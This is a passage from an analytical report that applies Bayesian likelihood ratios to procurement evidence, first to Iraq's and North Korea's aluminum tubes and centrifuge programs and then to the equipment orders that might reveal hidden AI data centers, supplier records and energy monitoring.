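Political pressure is the most disputed explanation. The commission found no evidence of it, and the analysts it questioned all denied that pressure had changed their judgments. Albright notes that senior officials had taken a public position before the final vote, and says that several dissenters privately feared for their careers or funding. In an interview with the commission, an Energy Department analyst denied any pressure but admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its program.

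The CIA and DIA judged the tubes to be centrifuge parts in 2001, well before the administration's public campaign in September 2002, so the campaign can't have produced that judgment. Pressure is a better explanation for the Energy Department's reluctance to dissent fully. The public statements have a different explanation, because officials chose to leave out the dissent, whatever the analysts had concluded.

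In October 2004, Rice acknowledged the debate about the tubes but stressed the evidence taken together (VOA, *Rice Stands by Pre-War Assessment of Iraqi Nuclear Ambitions*, 2004). The commission found the rest of that evidence unpersuasive. For example, the estimate's claim that Saddam Hussein took a personal interest in the tubes rested on one report from a foreign service, and two CIA officers who attended the meeting remembered the conversation differently.

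The last explanation is that the agencies had good reason to suspect Iraq. In November 1990 they had judged Iraq unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned it had been much closer, and in 2002 they worried about being surprised again. The political scientist Robert Jervis, who reviewed the official inquiries in 2006, argued that the agencies' conclusion was wrong but plausible, and that better analysis would mainly have made them less certain.

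Iraq's history justified a fairly high prior, but analysts also let it influence how they read the evidence. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story, and some analysts treated the claim as further evidence of guilt. But Iraq would have said the same thing if it was telling the truth. If Iraq would certainly say this when it was true and had a 90% chance of saying it when it was false, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 and should very slightly lower the estimated probability that the tubes were for centrifuges.

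A plausible prior also can't explain why the agencies called the tubes compelling evidence. If the prior is 50% and there was a 60% chance that Iraq would order the tubes for rockets, the order raises the estimate only to 53%. The agencies could therefore have kept suspecting Iraq without giving the tubes much weight. This fits Jervis's conclusion, since a correct reading of the tubes would have left the agencies about as suspicious as before the order.

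## Combining several purchases and counting what is missing

When Condoleezza Rice defended the judgment on Iraq in 2004, she stressed the evidence taken as a whole. Several weak signs can add up to a strong case, but only if each one adds new information. An analyst can easily count the same fact several times, or fail to consider that nobody saw some of the purchases a real program would have made.

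### When to multiply likelihood ratios

For two pieces of evidence, A and B, the combined ratio is:

ratio for A and B = (ratio for A) × (ratio for B, given A)

An analyst can use the ordinary ratio for B in the last term only if learning A would not change the chance of B, both among countries with a hidden program and among countries without one.

Suppose a tube has three unusual features, each found in half of the tubes that programs order and a tenth of the tubes that other buyers order. Each feature then has a ratio of 5. The table shows how the relationship between the features affects the combined ratio. All numbers are illustrative.

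| Relation between the features | All three, with a program | All three, without one | Ratio | Chance of a program, from a 5% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.125 | 0.001 | 125 | 87% |
| Partly dependent | 0.3 | 0.04 | 7.5 | 28% |
| One drawing fixes all three | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 21% |

The middle row assumes that a tube with the first feature also has the second 75% of the time if there is a program and 50% of the time if there isn't, and that a tube with both has the third 80% of the time whether or not there is a program. Even this partial dependence removes most of the apparent strength of the evidence. Iraq's engineers took the alloy, length, diameter and wall thickness of their tubes from a single rocket, so an analyst who scored those features separately would have counted one design choice four times.

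Repeated orders also help distinguish between two explanations only if one makes them more likely than the other. After Jordan seized the first shipment of tubes bound for Iraq, another Iraqi trading company took over the contract, Albright reports. If a centrifuge program and a rocket factory would each try again nine times out of ten after losing a shipment, the new attempt has a likelihood ratio of 1 and favors neither explanation. Iraq's approaches to 11 countries, which Colin Powell cited, showed how badly it wanted the tubes but revealed little about why.

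Two reports of one order can also look like two orders. Israel Defense's *Unraveling North Korea's Centrifuge Program* lists an attempt in 2003, four years after a similar one, to buy three frequency converters, which control the speed of centrifuge motors. A press account quoted in Prairie Pundit's blog post *North Korea's intentions demonstrated by their attempted purchases* (2003) says that a ship left Kobe in April 2003 with three "direct-current stabilizers" for North Korea. These are probably the same three devices under different names.

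Dependence between purchases can also make the combined evidence stronger than the product of the separate ratios. Suppose half of all programs make everything at home. The other half buy abroad, and each of these orders centrifuge tubes with probability 0.6 and, independently, centrifuge magnets with probability 0.6. Each item then turns up in 30% of programs. If 3% of countries without a program order each item, each item has a ratio of 10, and multiplying the two gives 100. But both items turn up together in 18% of programs and, if the innocent orders are unrelated, in only 0.09% of other countries, a ratio of 200. A program that buys one part abroad probably buys others there too, while a rocket factory's order for tubes and a loudspeaker factory's order for magnets coincide only by chance. The advantage disappears if a single factory has an ordinary use for both items.

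### When nobody sees the companion goods

If a purchase would raise the estimate, then looking for it and not finding it has to lower the estimate at least slightly. The ratio for seeing nothing is:

(1 − chance of seeing the purchase with a program) / (1 − chance of seeing it without one)

How much a missing purchase counts against a program depends on how likely analysts were to notice it. The chance of seeing a purchase is the chance that the program makes it multiplied by the chance that analysts notice it. Suppose 80% of programs would buy a certain bearing abroad and almost nobody else would. If analysts notice 90% of such purchases, finding none has a likelihood ratio of 0.28 and lowers an estimate of 50% to about 22%. If they notice only 10%, the ratio is 0.92 and the estimate falls only to about 48%.

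The Energy Department's experts used this argument about Iraq. The CIA thought that Iraq needed 25,000 centrifuges to make enough uranium for two weapons a year. By Albright's count, each machine would also have needed two bearings, an outer casing and two end caps, or 125,000 parts for the whole plant. That doesn't include the special metals and oils, many of which Iraq could not legally import. Intelligence agencies had found the tube order easily, so the experts expected them to find some of these other orders too, but the agencies had found none.

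The analyst from the previous section thought the rocket factory was very unlikely to order the tubes, and so put the chance of a hidden program at 73%. Suppose a program ready to order 60,000 rotors would have a 90% chance of having also begun buying the four kinds of companion goods, and analysts would have a 40% chance of noticing each kind. If those chances are independent, analysts would miss all four about 13% of the time. The chance of seeing none of these purchases if a program exists is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.13, or about 0.22, so seeing none lowers the analyst's estimate from 73% to about 37%.

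The four chances may not be independent. If one trader handled every order, intelligence agencies would probably intercept either all of them or none. With a 40% chance of intercepting them all, the chance of seeing nothing rises to 0.64, and the estimate falls only to 63%. Missing purchases, like observed ones, can therefore be correlated, and an analyst who counts a dozen missing items as separate clues will clear a country too quickly.

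Albright's account also depends on Iraq handling the other orders as carelessly as the tubes. The CIA could have replied that Iraq had a ready explanation for the tubes but none for centrifuge bearings, so a centrifuge program would have hidden the bearing orders better. Iraq had bought many centrifuge components in secret before 1991. The CIA's reply would have been reasonable and would have weakened the Energy Department's argument, but the CIA would have had to concede that the tubes had a believable innocent explanation.

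The absence of companion goods became much stronger evidence against a program once people could search inside Iraq. Neither the inspectors in 2002 and 2003 nor the American investigators after the war found signs that Iraq had bought other centrifuge parts in large numbers. If such a search would miss a real program only one time in 20, finding nothing lowers the same 73% probability of a program to about 12%.

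The argument also works better against a large program than a small one. A workshop with a dozen experimental centrifuges would need only a dozen sets of parts, which it could make by hand or carry in luggage.

### Why secrecy means little under sanctions

Concealment has its own likelihood ratio, which depends mainly on how often ordinary buyers in the same position disguise their purchases. Suppose that in a country free to import a certain valve, 60% of weapons buyers and 5% of ordinary buyers would disguise the order. The likelihood ratio is then 12. If sanctions ban the valve for everyone, perhaps 95% of weapons buyers and 90% of ordinary buyers would disguise it, and the ratio falls to about 1.06.

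Signs of concealment also tend to occur together. A buyer who needs to hide an order may use a front company, a false description and an indirect shipping route, all as a result of one decision. For a buyer under sanctions, the combined likelihood ratio of all three may still be close to 1.

How openly a buyer acts can also be evidence. Iraq's buyers in Jordan advertised for tubes on an aluminum-industry website, according to the Australian dealer, and negotiated by ordinary telephone, e-mail and fax. Critics of the CIA found this odd for a nuclear program. If 30% of centrifuge programs and 60% of rocket factories would buy this openly, the openness has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 for a centrifuge program over a rocket factory. The openness is also why the missing bearings seemed significant, so an analyst should not count it at full strength both times.

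### North Korea's aluminum tubes

On April 3, 2003, the cargo ship Ville de Virgo left Hamburg carrying aluminum pipes declared as aircraft material for China. German intelligence found that they were going to North Korea. According to a press account quoted by Prairie Pundit, French and German authorities tracked the ship to the eastern Mediterranean and seized the pipes on April 12. Investigators uncovered a plan to buy as many as 2,000 pipes, enough for perhaps 3,500 centrifuges.

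OODA Loop (2003) summarises the charges against three German businessmen. Prosecutors in Stuttgart said the shipment contained more than 200 British-made tubes ordered by a North Korean state company. They also said the main suspect, the manager of a German firm, had no export permit.

The order was part of a larger effort. AFP's *NKorea Obtains Aluminium Pipes From Russia For Uranium Program* (2005), which cites a Japanese newspaper, reports that North Korea sought 200 tons of pipe from Germany and had obtained 150 tons from Russia. The 200 tons and the 2,000 pipes probably describe the same plan, which would make each pipe weigh about 100 kilograms. An Iraqi tube with the dimensions in the previous section weighed about two kilograms, so "aluminum tubes" accurately described two very different objects.

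Albright (2007) writes in *North Korea's Alleged Large-Scale Enrichment Plant* that North Korea sought thousands of 6000-series aluminum tubes from Germany and Russia in the early 2000s. This alloy is easy to buy, while few companies can extrude Iraq's 7075 alloy, so an analyst who judged only by how exotic the metal was would have wrongly suspected Iraq rather than North Korea. The North Korean tubes stood out because they matched a known component, the outer casing of a P-2-type centrifuge. The P-2 is a Pakistani copy of a German machine, with a maraging steel rotor inside a stationary aluminum casing.

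North Korea already had this design. *North Korea's Long Path to Uranium Enrichment Capacity* (Heinonen, 2020) reports that Pakistan supplied about two dozen P-1 and P-2 centrifuges, along with other equipment and a small amount of uranium hexafluoride. Accounts of the delivery date range from the late 1990s to 2002.

American analysts knew of the tube purchases before the German seizure. They were shocked when they calculated that North Korea had imported enough tubes for 4,000 centrifuges, according to 38 North's *Happiness is a Warm CNC Machine Tool* (2013). In October 2002, US officials accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment program. On November 19, the CIA told Congress of "clear evidence" that North Korea had begun building a centrifuge plant, which could make enough uranium for two or more weapons a year "as soon as mid-decade". The accusation helped end a 1994 agreement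 that had frozen North Korea's plutonium production, and North Korea restarted its reactor.

### How confidence fell and then recovered

The CIA's later reports to Congress were vaguer. Arms Control Wonk's *The Incredible Shrinking HEU Program* (2007) traces the change in wording from "constructing" a plant in November 2002 to having the "goal" of constructing one. In early 2007 two senior officials, Joseph DeTrani and Christopher Hill, gave testimony that the press took as a retreat from the 2002 claim.

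Nobody in this dispute doubted that North Korea was interested in enrichment. The disagreement was only about the scale of the effort, a distinction that reporters often missed, according to Arms Control Wonk (2010). That is why Michael Green, a former White House official, could say in Fox News' *North Korean Tubes Found to Be Contaminated With Uranium Traces* that no American agency had disputed that the program existed, while other officials privately called the evidence for a plant thin.

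Albright argued in 2007 that North Korea probably did not have a large centrifuge plant, mainly because nobody had detected large purchases of the more sensitive centrifuge parts it would have needed to buy abroad. He gave three other explanations for the tubes. The government might have bought whatever it could for a centrifuge effort and stored it, it might have bought the tubes for another country, or it might have planned a plant and given up.

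The table shows the disagreement using illustrative numbers for three hypotheses. The first row gives an analyst's starting estimates, and the other rows show how the tube order and the missing parts change them. The numbers assume that a country with no program would order tubes for thousands of machines with probability 0.02, a country with a small research effort with probability 0.1, and a country building a production plant with probability 0.6.

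| | No program | Small research effort | Production plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tube order | 5% | 65% | 30% |
| After the tube order | under 1% | 26% | 73% |
| No other large orders seen, if a plant would stay unseen 10% of the time | 1% | 77% | 21% |
| No other large orders seen, if a plant would stay unseen 60% of the time | 1% | 37% | 62% |

The tubes indicate that North Korea almost certainly had a program, whatever one assumes about detection. The strength of the evidence that it was building a plant depends on how good the detection was. An analyst who trusted the detection would have ended close to Albright's view, and one who did not would have stayed close to the CIA's.

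In late 2007 North Korea gave the United States a piece of smelted aluminum tubing to show that it had used the tubes for conventional purposes. Kessler's *Uranium found on North Korean tubes* reported that American scientists found traces of enriched uranium on it. The traces didn't settle whether the tubes had been used for enrichment, because they could have come from the Pakistani centrifuges that North Korea already had. Inspectors had traced uranium on Iranian equipment to Pakistani centrifuges too.

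In *Analyzing NORK U* (Arms Control Wonk, 2008), the physicist James Acton guesses that laboratory tests had matched the particles to Pakistan. He notes that a match would suggest that North Korea had never run a centrifuge successfully, but would not prove it, because North Korea might have chosen harmless samples. Failing to find a particle is weak evidence that it was never there. Since the traces may have come from the Pakistani machines, the two pieces of evidence overlap. If equipment would pick up traces half the time in a country that ran its own centrifuges and 30% of the time in one that had only handled the Pakistani ones, the traces have a likelihood ratio of about 1.7.

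Dating the particles could resolve this overlap. Arms Control Wonk's *NORK HEU 3 1/2 Years Old?* (2009) reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency thought one particle had come from enrichment in mid-2004. If so, the particle could not have arrived on the Pakistani centrifuges, because every reported delivery date is earlier. The claim would have been strong evidence if right, but the intelligence agencies disagreed about it.

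On October 8, 2010, UPI (2010) reported on a new study by Albright and Paul Brannan. They thought that North Korea had moved to at least a pilot plant, but they found no evidence that it had bought the materials for about 3,000 centrifuges. On November 12, North Korean officials showed the American nuclear scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall at Yongbyon, their main nuclear site.

Hecker (2010), in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*, says he had expected a few small cascades but saw more than a thousand centrifuges. The engineers told him there were 2,000. The casings appeared to be smooth aluminum, about 20 centimeters wide and 1.8 meters high. The chief process engineer said the rotors contained iron, so Hecker concluded that the machines were most likely P-2s. He could not confirm that the plant was running. Photographs that North Korea's state news agency later published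 also show casings consistent with the P-2, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Facilities*.

The hall supports the CIA's view of what the tubes were for, but not its timetable. The engineers told Hecker construction had begun only in April 2009, well after the middle of the decade, so Albright may have been right in 2007 that no large plant existed. North Korea said it had made all the components itself, so nobody outside the country knows whether the imported tubes ended up in that hall.

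The evidence available at the time supported a different verdict on North Korea's tubes than on Iraq's. By 2003, analysts had good reason to think North Korea owned a centrifuge whose casing matched the tubes. Iraq had given up its aluminum rotor design in 1989 and would have had to cut and thin its tubes to make a rotor. It had also declared, years before the order, a rocket that used exactly these tubes. North Korea did not offer a sample to support its conventional explanation until 2007, after melting it down.

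The missing purchases were the weakest evidence in the North Korean case. Heinonen wrote in 2020 that there was still no evidence of North Korea buying maraging steel, which P-2 rotors need. If Hecker was right about the machines, North Korea had obtained or made enough of it for 2,000 rotors without anyone noticing. The plant had also gone undetected in the middle of a site under close satellite surveillance. For North Korea, the last row of the table was probably more accurate than the row above it.

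### Buyers who know the signs

A buyer who knows what signs analysts look for can avoid leaving them. NK News' *North Korea smuggled nuclear weapons equipment from Spain* (2025) describes a 2022 case in which a vacuum furnace suitable for melting uranium reached North Korea through Mexico, South Africa and China. Someone had falsified the customs codes, so a search of trade records for furnaces bound for a suspicious destination would have missed the shipment.

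Suppose that 30% of past programs ordered a part with a known specification and 3% of other countries did, a likelihood ratio of 10. If program buyers then learn that the specification attracts attention, and only 5% of later programs order it, the ratio falls to about 1.7. An analyst who still uses 10 will raise a 5% prior to 34% instead of the correct 8%. The absence of an order also becomes weaker evidence against a program, because its ratio moves from 0.72 to 0.98.

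The analyst usually does not know whether the buyers have changed their habits. If there is a 60% chance that they have, the probability that a program orders the part is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.15, and the ratio is 5. That is a better estimate than the historical 10, and the analyst should lower it further as years pass or more prosecutions make the indicator public.

Smugglers can easily use a false customs code, so paperwork clues will probably become unreliable quickly, likely including those for smuggled AI chips. Clues from the goods themselves should last longer because the goods are harder to change. Heinonen thinks that North Korea may use weaker, domestically made materials, but its centrifuges would then produce less enriched uranium.

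A cover story also has to fit the price. exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* describes a trial over metal preforms, unfinished parts about 200 millimeters long and less than 12 millimeters wide. They might have passed for pen parts, but each cost about 20 German marks, far more than a pen preform would. A centrifuge expert testified that they were for scoops, the small tubes that draw gas out of a centrifuge. A smuggler could copy a pen maker's paperwork but would struggle to buy a special alloy in that shape for what a pen maker pays.

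A program can also choose parts that a local industry already buys. If it designs its casings around a pipe that the country's oil industry uses, its orders are hard to distinguish from the oil industry's, though the machine is less suitable. The innocent purchase rate for that pipe is then high, so the specification has a ratio close to 1.

An indicator loses its value faster when governments publish warnings about it. In 2020 the U.S. Departments of State, the Treasury and Commerce issued the *North Korea Ballistic Missile Procurement Advisory*, which describes North Korea's deceptive techniques so that companies can recognise them, but North Korean buyers can read it too. Keeping an indicator secret preserves its value for longer, but then suppliers can't spot the suspicious order and outsiders can't check the analyst's ratio, as happened when Albright withheld the dimensions of Iran's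 centrifuge magnets.

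## Transformers, turbines, switchgear and cooling plant as signs of an AI data center

A smuggler can change a part's dimensions or its customs code, but a hidden AI program would find it hard to avoid buying transformers, switchgear and cooling plant. Steelworks and hospitals buy them too, so an analyst who learns of an order has to work through several questions:

1. Is the equipment for one large user of electricity, or for the general grid?
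2. Is that user a data center?
3. Does the data center mainly run AI chips?
4. Will its owner use it for frontier training runs?
5. Is the owner hiding it?

Each question arises only if the answer to the previous one is yes, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose an order is certainly for a single user that will draw 100 megawatts, and that 30% of such users are data centers, half of those data centers run AI, 20% of the AI sites do frontier training, and 5% of the training sites are hidden. (All probabilities here and below are illustrative.) The chance that the order is for a hidden training site is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.0015, or about one in 670. An item may be strong evidence on one of these questions and no evidence on the others.

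### Who else buys the equipment

Large power transformers lower the voltage of a transmission line to a level a site can use. Power companies buy them for new substations, and aluminum smelters, steelworks, railways and wind farms buy them too. Switchgear, the breakers and switches that connect and protect circuits, goes to the same customers. Trench Group, a maker of high-voltage equipment, serves more than 800 utilities and data-center operators, according to Teleborsa's *GE Vernova rivede al rialzo guidance 2026 dopo solito terzo trimestre* (2026). A data center may also get its transformer through the local power company, so the order can carry the power company's name without anyone trying to hide the data center.

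Power companies are also the usual buyers of gas turbines, along with oil and gas producers and large factories. Data centers now buy them too because a grid connection can take 7 to 10 years in some cities. That figure comes from *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026), an article by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data-center forecasts to investors.

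Oracle and the developer STACK Infrastructure plan a data center campus in New Mexico. The applicant sought permits for two separate gas plants. In each application, it promised to keep the plant's nitrogen oxide emissions just under 250 tons a year, the level at which stricter rules apply, but state officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. One application listed 34 turbines. In April 2026 Oracle withdrew both applications and applied to install fuel cells instead.

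The permit files gave outsiders a more exact count of turbines than a customs record would have, but anyone counting only turbines would have lost track of the site in April. The split into two plants, each just under a legal limit, would look like concealment in a weapons case, but here a well-known company did it openly to get through an air-quality review. A similar split elsewhere is therefore only weak evidence that the owner is hiding a program.

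Hospitals, airports, telephone networks and waterworks all buy backup generators. The quantity is more informative than the type, because most factories back up only their safety systems and controls, while a data center often buys enough generators to carry its entire load. A site that only trains models may buy fewer because it can save the state of a training run and resume after a power cut, whereas a site that answers customers' requests has to keep running.

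Chillers, the machines that cool water for a building, are in offices, shopping centers, drug factories and hospitals. They often stand on the roof or beside the building, where analysts can count them in satellite images. In New Jersey the developer DataOne announced 100 megawatts of capacity for the cloud company Nebius by the end of 2025. Images from that September showed chillers for 25 megawatts being installed on the roof, and the next batch was still incomplete on December 15. Knuhtsen and his co-authors also used missing chillers to predict delays at a site in Denton, Texas. They already knew that both sites were data centers and used the chillers to judge how much was ready, which is much easier than telling an unknown data center from a drug factory.

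### Order shares and lead times in 2026

An analyst needs to know what share of orders comes from data centers before judging any single order. GE Vernova (2026), a large American maker of turbines and grid equipment, reported more than $5 billion in data-center orders for the first half of 2026, over twice its total for all of 2025. Its orders from all customers were $24.2 billion in the second quarter and, according to its first-quarter results, $18.3 billion in the first, so data centers accounted for about 12% of the half-year's orders by value. Their share of electrical equipment orders was probably higher, because the $5 billion seems to cover only the company's electrification business, while the total includes turbines and service contracts.

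These shares go out of date quickly. Utility Dive reported in October 2025 that the largest data-center operators had ordered $900 million of GE Vernova's equipment since January, compared with $600 million in all of 2024. Growth has not been steady. In the third quarter of 2026, the company's total orders rose 96% on a year earlier while its electrification orders fell 9%, according to finanzen.at's *GE Vernova's Orders Jumped 96%* (2026).

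The figure for Texas is much higher. As of April 2026, the state's grid operator was assessing requests from large users for more than 410 gigawatts, over 87% of it for data centers. The state's record demand is about 85 gigawatts, so most of these projects can't be built soon, if ever. Knuhtsen and colleagues count 311 gigawatts as phantom data centers. If those are excluded and every other request is genuine, data centers account for about 46 of the remaining 99 gigawatts, or 46%. A request to connect to the grid, like the Iranian web inquiry for magnets, commits the applicant to little, so an analyst would be overconfident to use 87% as the prior probability that a site that had ordered equipment was a data center.

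Most critical equipment takes more than a year to arrive. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric are booked out for three to four years on their main product lines. Suppliers quote three to five years for the tap-changer bushing, a small part that a transformer can't ship without. Gas turbines take even longer. By the end of June, GE Vernova had 116 gigawatts of gas equipment on order or reserved, almost six years of output at its current rate of about 20 gigawatts a year. If it expands output as planned, to 24 gigawatts in 2028 and 30 in 2030, it would clear that queue around the end of 2030. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that customers were reserving turbines for delivery in 2031, which fits this estimate. The queue had reached 122 gigawatts by the end of September, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall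 Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026).

A queue this long could give an analyst years of warning, but early orders give few details. Large operators now reserve transformers and switchgear while they are still planning a site, and for on-site power systems they commonly pay 10 to 15% in advance to hold a place. A reservation shows that a buyer with money expects to need power, but it may not show where. If a project fails, the manufacturer gives its place to the next customer. Particle News' *GE Vernova beats on revenue reaffirms outlook as orders jump*, a brief news summary, says that large cloud companies made up about a third of GE Vernova's paid reservations in late 2025. An analyst would need other reports to confirm that figure before relying on it.

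### Why rack cooling is more specific than a transformer

A transformer's specification depends on the voltage and size of the load, and hardly at all on whether the load is a furnace or a computer. Cooling equipment has to fit what it cools, so its specification depends more on the use.

The amount of air or water needed to carry heat away is:

flow = heat ÷ (heat capacity per cubic meter × temperature rise)

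A rack, or cabinet of servers, with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips draws roughly 120 kilowatts. Air absorbs about 1.2 kilojoules per cubic meter for each degree Celsius it warms. If the air warms by 15 degrees passing through the rack, cooling takes 120 ÷ (1.2 × 15), or about 6.7 cubic meters of air per second. The front of a rack measures a little over one square meter, so the air would have to blow through it at more than 5 meters per second, and faster where the servers block the way. A conventional 10-kilowatt rack needs a twelfth as much air, which ordinary fans can supply.

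Water holds about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air. A 120-kilowatt rack needs only about two liters of water a second, which fits through a pipe a few centimeters wide. Operators therefore run liquid through metal plates that sit directly on the chips, and they buy units that pump clean coolant to each rack at a controlled temperature.

Cooling plates shaped for particular processors, and pipes that branch to dozens of servers in a standard cabinet, distinguish AI sites from heavy industry, because a steelworks has no use for them. Water cooling and heat density alone don't, because factories use water cooling too, and an electric arc furnace packs far more power into a few square meters than any rack does. Weather services and weapons laboratories with supercomputers also use these plates and pipes, as do some cryptocurrency miners, so they remain the main alternative explanations.

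Not buying such equipment is weaker evidence that an operator has no AI data center, because the operator can put older or fewer chips in each rack, cool them with air, and accept a bigger building and longer cables. Baker and colleagues note that typical AI data centers have an unusually high energy density, and often their own substations or adjacent power plants, but that an owner could lower the density by spreading the chips out.

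Water bills are a poor guide to whether a site is an AI data center. Baker's team cites 1,800 to 2,900 liters per megawatt per hour for evaporative cooling, which is 4 to 7 million liters a day for a 100-megawatt site, but a site with chillers can avoid that water use by consuming more electricity.

### What each item adds

The table covers the same 100-megawatt user as before. Before any equipment is known, there is a 70% chance that it is a factory or something else that isn't a data center, 15% that it is an ordinary data center, 12% that it is an AI site that mainly does work other than frontier training, and 3% that it is a frontier training site. Three columns each give an order's likelihood ratio on one question, and the last two give the resulting chances.

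| Equipment ordered | Data center or other large user? | AI or ordinary data center? | Frontier training or other AI work? | Chance of an AI site | Chance of a frontier training site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known yet | | | | 15% | 3% |
| Large transformer and switchgear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15% | 3% |
| Gas turbines on site | 1.4 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 28% | 6% |
| Chillers for most of the site's heat | 6.5 | 1.2 | 1 | 40% | 8% |
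| Backup generators for the whole load | 41 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 43% | 6% |
| Liquid cooling for racks above 100 kilowatts | 440 | 17 | 1.2 | 94% | 21% |

The liquid-cooling row uses assumed order rates of 0.1% for other large users, 5% for ordinary data centers, 80% for AI sites without frontier training and 95% for frontier training sites. The 5% is the most important to check, because if ordinary data centers adopt the same dense racks and half of them order liquid cooling, the ratio falls from 17 to 1.7 and the chance that the site runs AI falls from 94% to about 62%.

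The transformer changes nothing in this table because the analyst already knew that the user would draw 100 megawatts. If the analyst had not known this, the transformer would have helped to establish it. But if power companies buy four such transformers for the general grid for every one that serves a single customer, an order by itself has only a 20% chance of being for a single large user.

None of these items helps show whether the owner is hiding the site, since a hidden training site needs the same cooling as a declared one. The liquid-cooling order puts the chance of a training site at 21%, and 5% of training sites are hidden, so the chance of a hidden training site is about 1%. This is seven times the starting figure but still very small, and stronger proof that the site runs AI would barely raise it.

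Honest buyers are often secretive about these purchases too. Knuhtsen and colleagues list using a shell company as one ordinary way for a developer to secure land, and they say that few American operators admit to buying Chinese electrical equipment. If 80% of hidden sites and 40% of lawful ones bought land through a shell company, finding one would only double the odds that a site was hidden (a likelihood ratio of 2).

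The same order is much stronger evidence in some countries than in others. Suppose a hidden training site would lead to an order for 100 megawatts of rack cooling with probability 0.7. In a country with no commercial AI industry, where somebody would place such an order anyway with probability 0.02, the order has a likelihood ratio of about 35 and raises the estimated probability of a hidden program from 5% to 65%. In a country where cloud companies would place one anyway with probability 0.95, the ratio is 1.04 and the estimate stays at about 5%. Cloud companies provide an innocent explanation for the order, as the rocket factory did for Iraq's aluminium tubes. The order books show that the cloud industry is growing fast.

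### Longer lead times as a sign of diversion

Harris and Harris (2025), in *America's Superintelligence Project*, a report by the consulting firm Gladstone AI, expected lead times on Chinese-made generators, transformers and other critical components to start to "lengthen mysteriously". They wrote that this would be a sign that China was quietly diverting equipment to its own facilities. They argued that China controls most of the industrial base for these parts, had just announced a trillion yuan of investment in AI infrastructure, and would hardly put American AI companies first. Harris and Harris told Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, that their report had circulated inside the Trump White House.

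Harris and Harris describe a plausible motive, but longer lead times are a weak sign of diversion. They concede in a footnote that if China were clever about it, buyers would blame the delays on higher demand, competing rush orders and shipping problems. Ordinary demand was already enough to cause delays. Production capacity for turbines and grid equipment is partly sold out for years, and dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Stromhunger* (2026) attributes the strong demand to the construction of AI data centers. If the probability of longer lead times is 0.95 with diversion and 0.8 without it, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2, and seeing longer lead times raises a 10% probability of diversion to only 12%.

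Events since then are slight evidence against a large diversion. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that equipment lead times have stabilized somewhat over the past year, though they remain long, and that Chinese manufacturers have increasingly eased American shortages over the same period. They think Elon Musk's company xAI probably uses transformers and breakers from the Chinese firm Sieyuan. If Chinese supply to American sites would grow with probability 0.2 under a large diversion and 0.6 otherwise, the likelihood ratio is one third. Seeing that growth would then lower a 10% suspicion to about 4%. The evidence for it comes from one commercial firm whose sources are partly private. China may also make enough transformers for both its own sites and foreign buyers, in which case it could build as many sites as it liked without delaying foreign orders.

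Comparing Chinese lead times with those of other countries would be a better test than a single trend. If Chinese lead times lengthen for every foreign customer while those of German, Japanese and American factories do not, higher world demand is a poor explanation. If this pattern has a probability of 0.5 under diversion and 0.1 without it, the likelihood ratio is 5, which would raise the 10% probability of diversion to about 36%. Tariffs, export rules or a surge in building by China's own power companies could also cause the pattern, so an analyst would need to see which Chinese buyers received the equipment. The comparison also fails if the other factories are waiting for Chinese components, because all lead times would then lengthen together.

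Even proof of diversion would not show a hidden program, because China announced its investment publicly and may want the transformers for data centers that it builds openly.

### Supplier records and energy monitoring

A single order is weak evidence, but a complete list of deliveries could be compared with the sites that owners have declared. Baker and colleagues suggest that data-center suppliers' public statements and private disclosures could help expose hidden AI sites, since a data center has many specialized components besides its chips. They also mention financial audits, in which an inspector checks whether an organization's spending adds up.

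SemiAnalysis says it tracks more than 550 equipment suppliers for its customers and matches them to over 6,000 facilities, without any legal power to demand records. Most of those facilities have owners with no reason to hide them from investors, so its success there is weak evidence that it could find a site whose owner has a reason to hide it.

Suppose an agreement requires owners to declare AI sites of this size, and a supplier's records show that liquid cooling for 100 megawatts went to an undeclared address. Assume that 5% of AI sites are hidden, and that equipment for one in ten honest AI sites also goes to an undeclared address, perhaps because it is sent to a warehouse first. Factories and ordinary data centers don't have to declare anything. Compared with the liquid-cooling row of the table, the chance of a hidden training site rises from 1% to about 5%, and the chance of a hidden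 AI site of any kind rises to about 24%. The chance that the site runs AI at all falls from 94% to 69%, because a missing declaration is more likely for an ordinary data center or a supercomputer than for an AI site. An inspector would have good reason to ask the owner about the site, but not enough evidence to accuse anyone.

Baker and colleagues rank supplier information among 15 supplementary methods, which they consider too limited in scope or too easy to evade to meet any of their verification goals. Audited documents, for example, can be forged. They add that evasion can create new evidence. An owner who builds underwater to avoid satellites may have to hire one of the few companies that can do the work, and an employee there might talk. In this report's terms, the owner would have replaced a common purchase with a rare one that has a much higher likelihood ratio.

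Wasil and colleagues propose monitoring energy instead, either with grid data obtained through espionage or with devices that measure activity on the grid. An analyst who knew how much energy reached a data center could estimate how much computation it performed, and so whether it exceeded an agreed size. As a precedent, they cite economists who compared China's electricity use with its reported growth to argue that the growth figures were too high. An inspector's task is harder, because it requires finding a particular building and not only a discrepancy in a national total.

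The proposal also assumes that the analyst already knows the site is a data center. A smelter's energy consumption can be converted to a number of computations too, but the result is meaningless. Even at a real data center, chips of different generations perform very different numbers of computations with the same energy. Wasil's team says that such coarse measurements may detect only large violations and that the conversion needs more research. This limitation matters at the scale that Baker and colleagues want to cover, which starts at thousands of chips. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, then 5,000 chips draw 7.5 megawatts, as much as many factories and hospital campuses.

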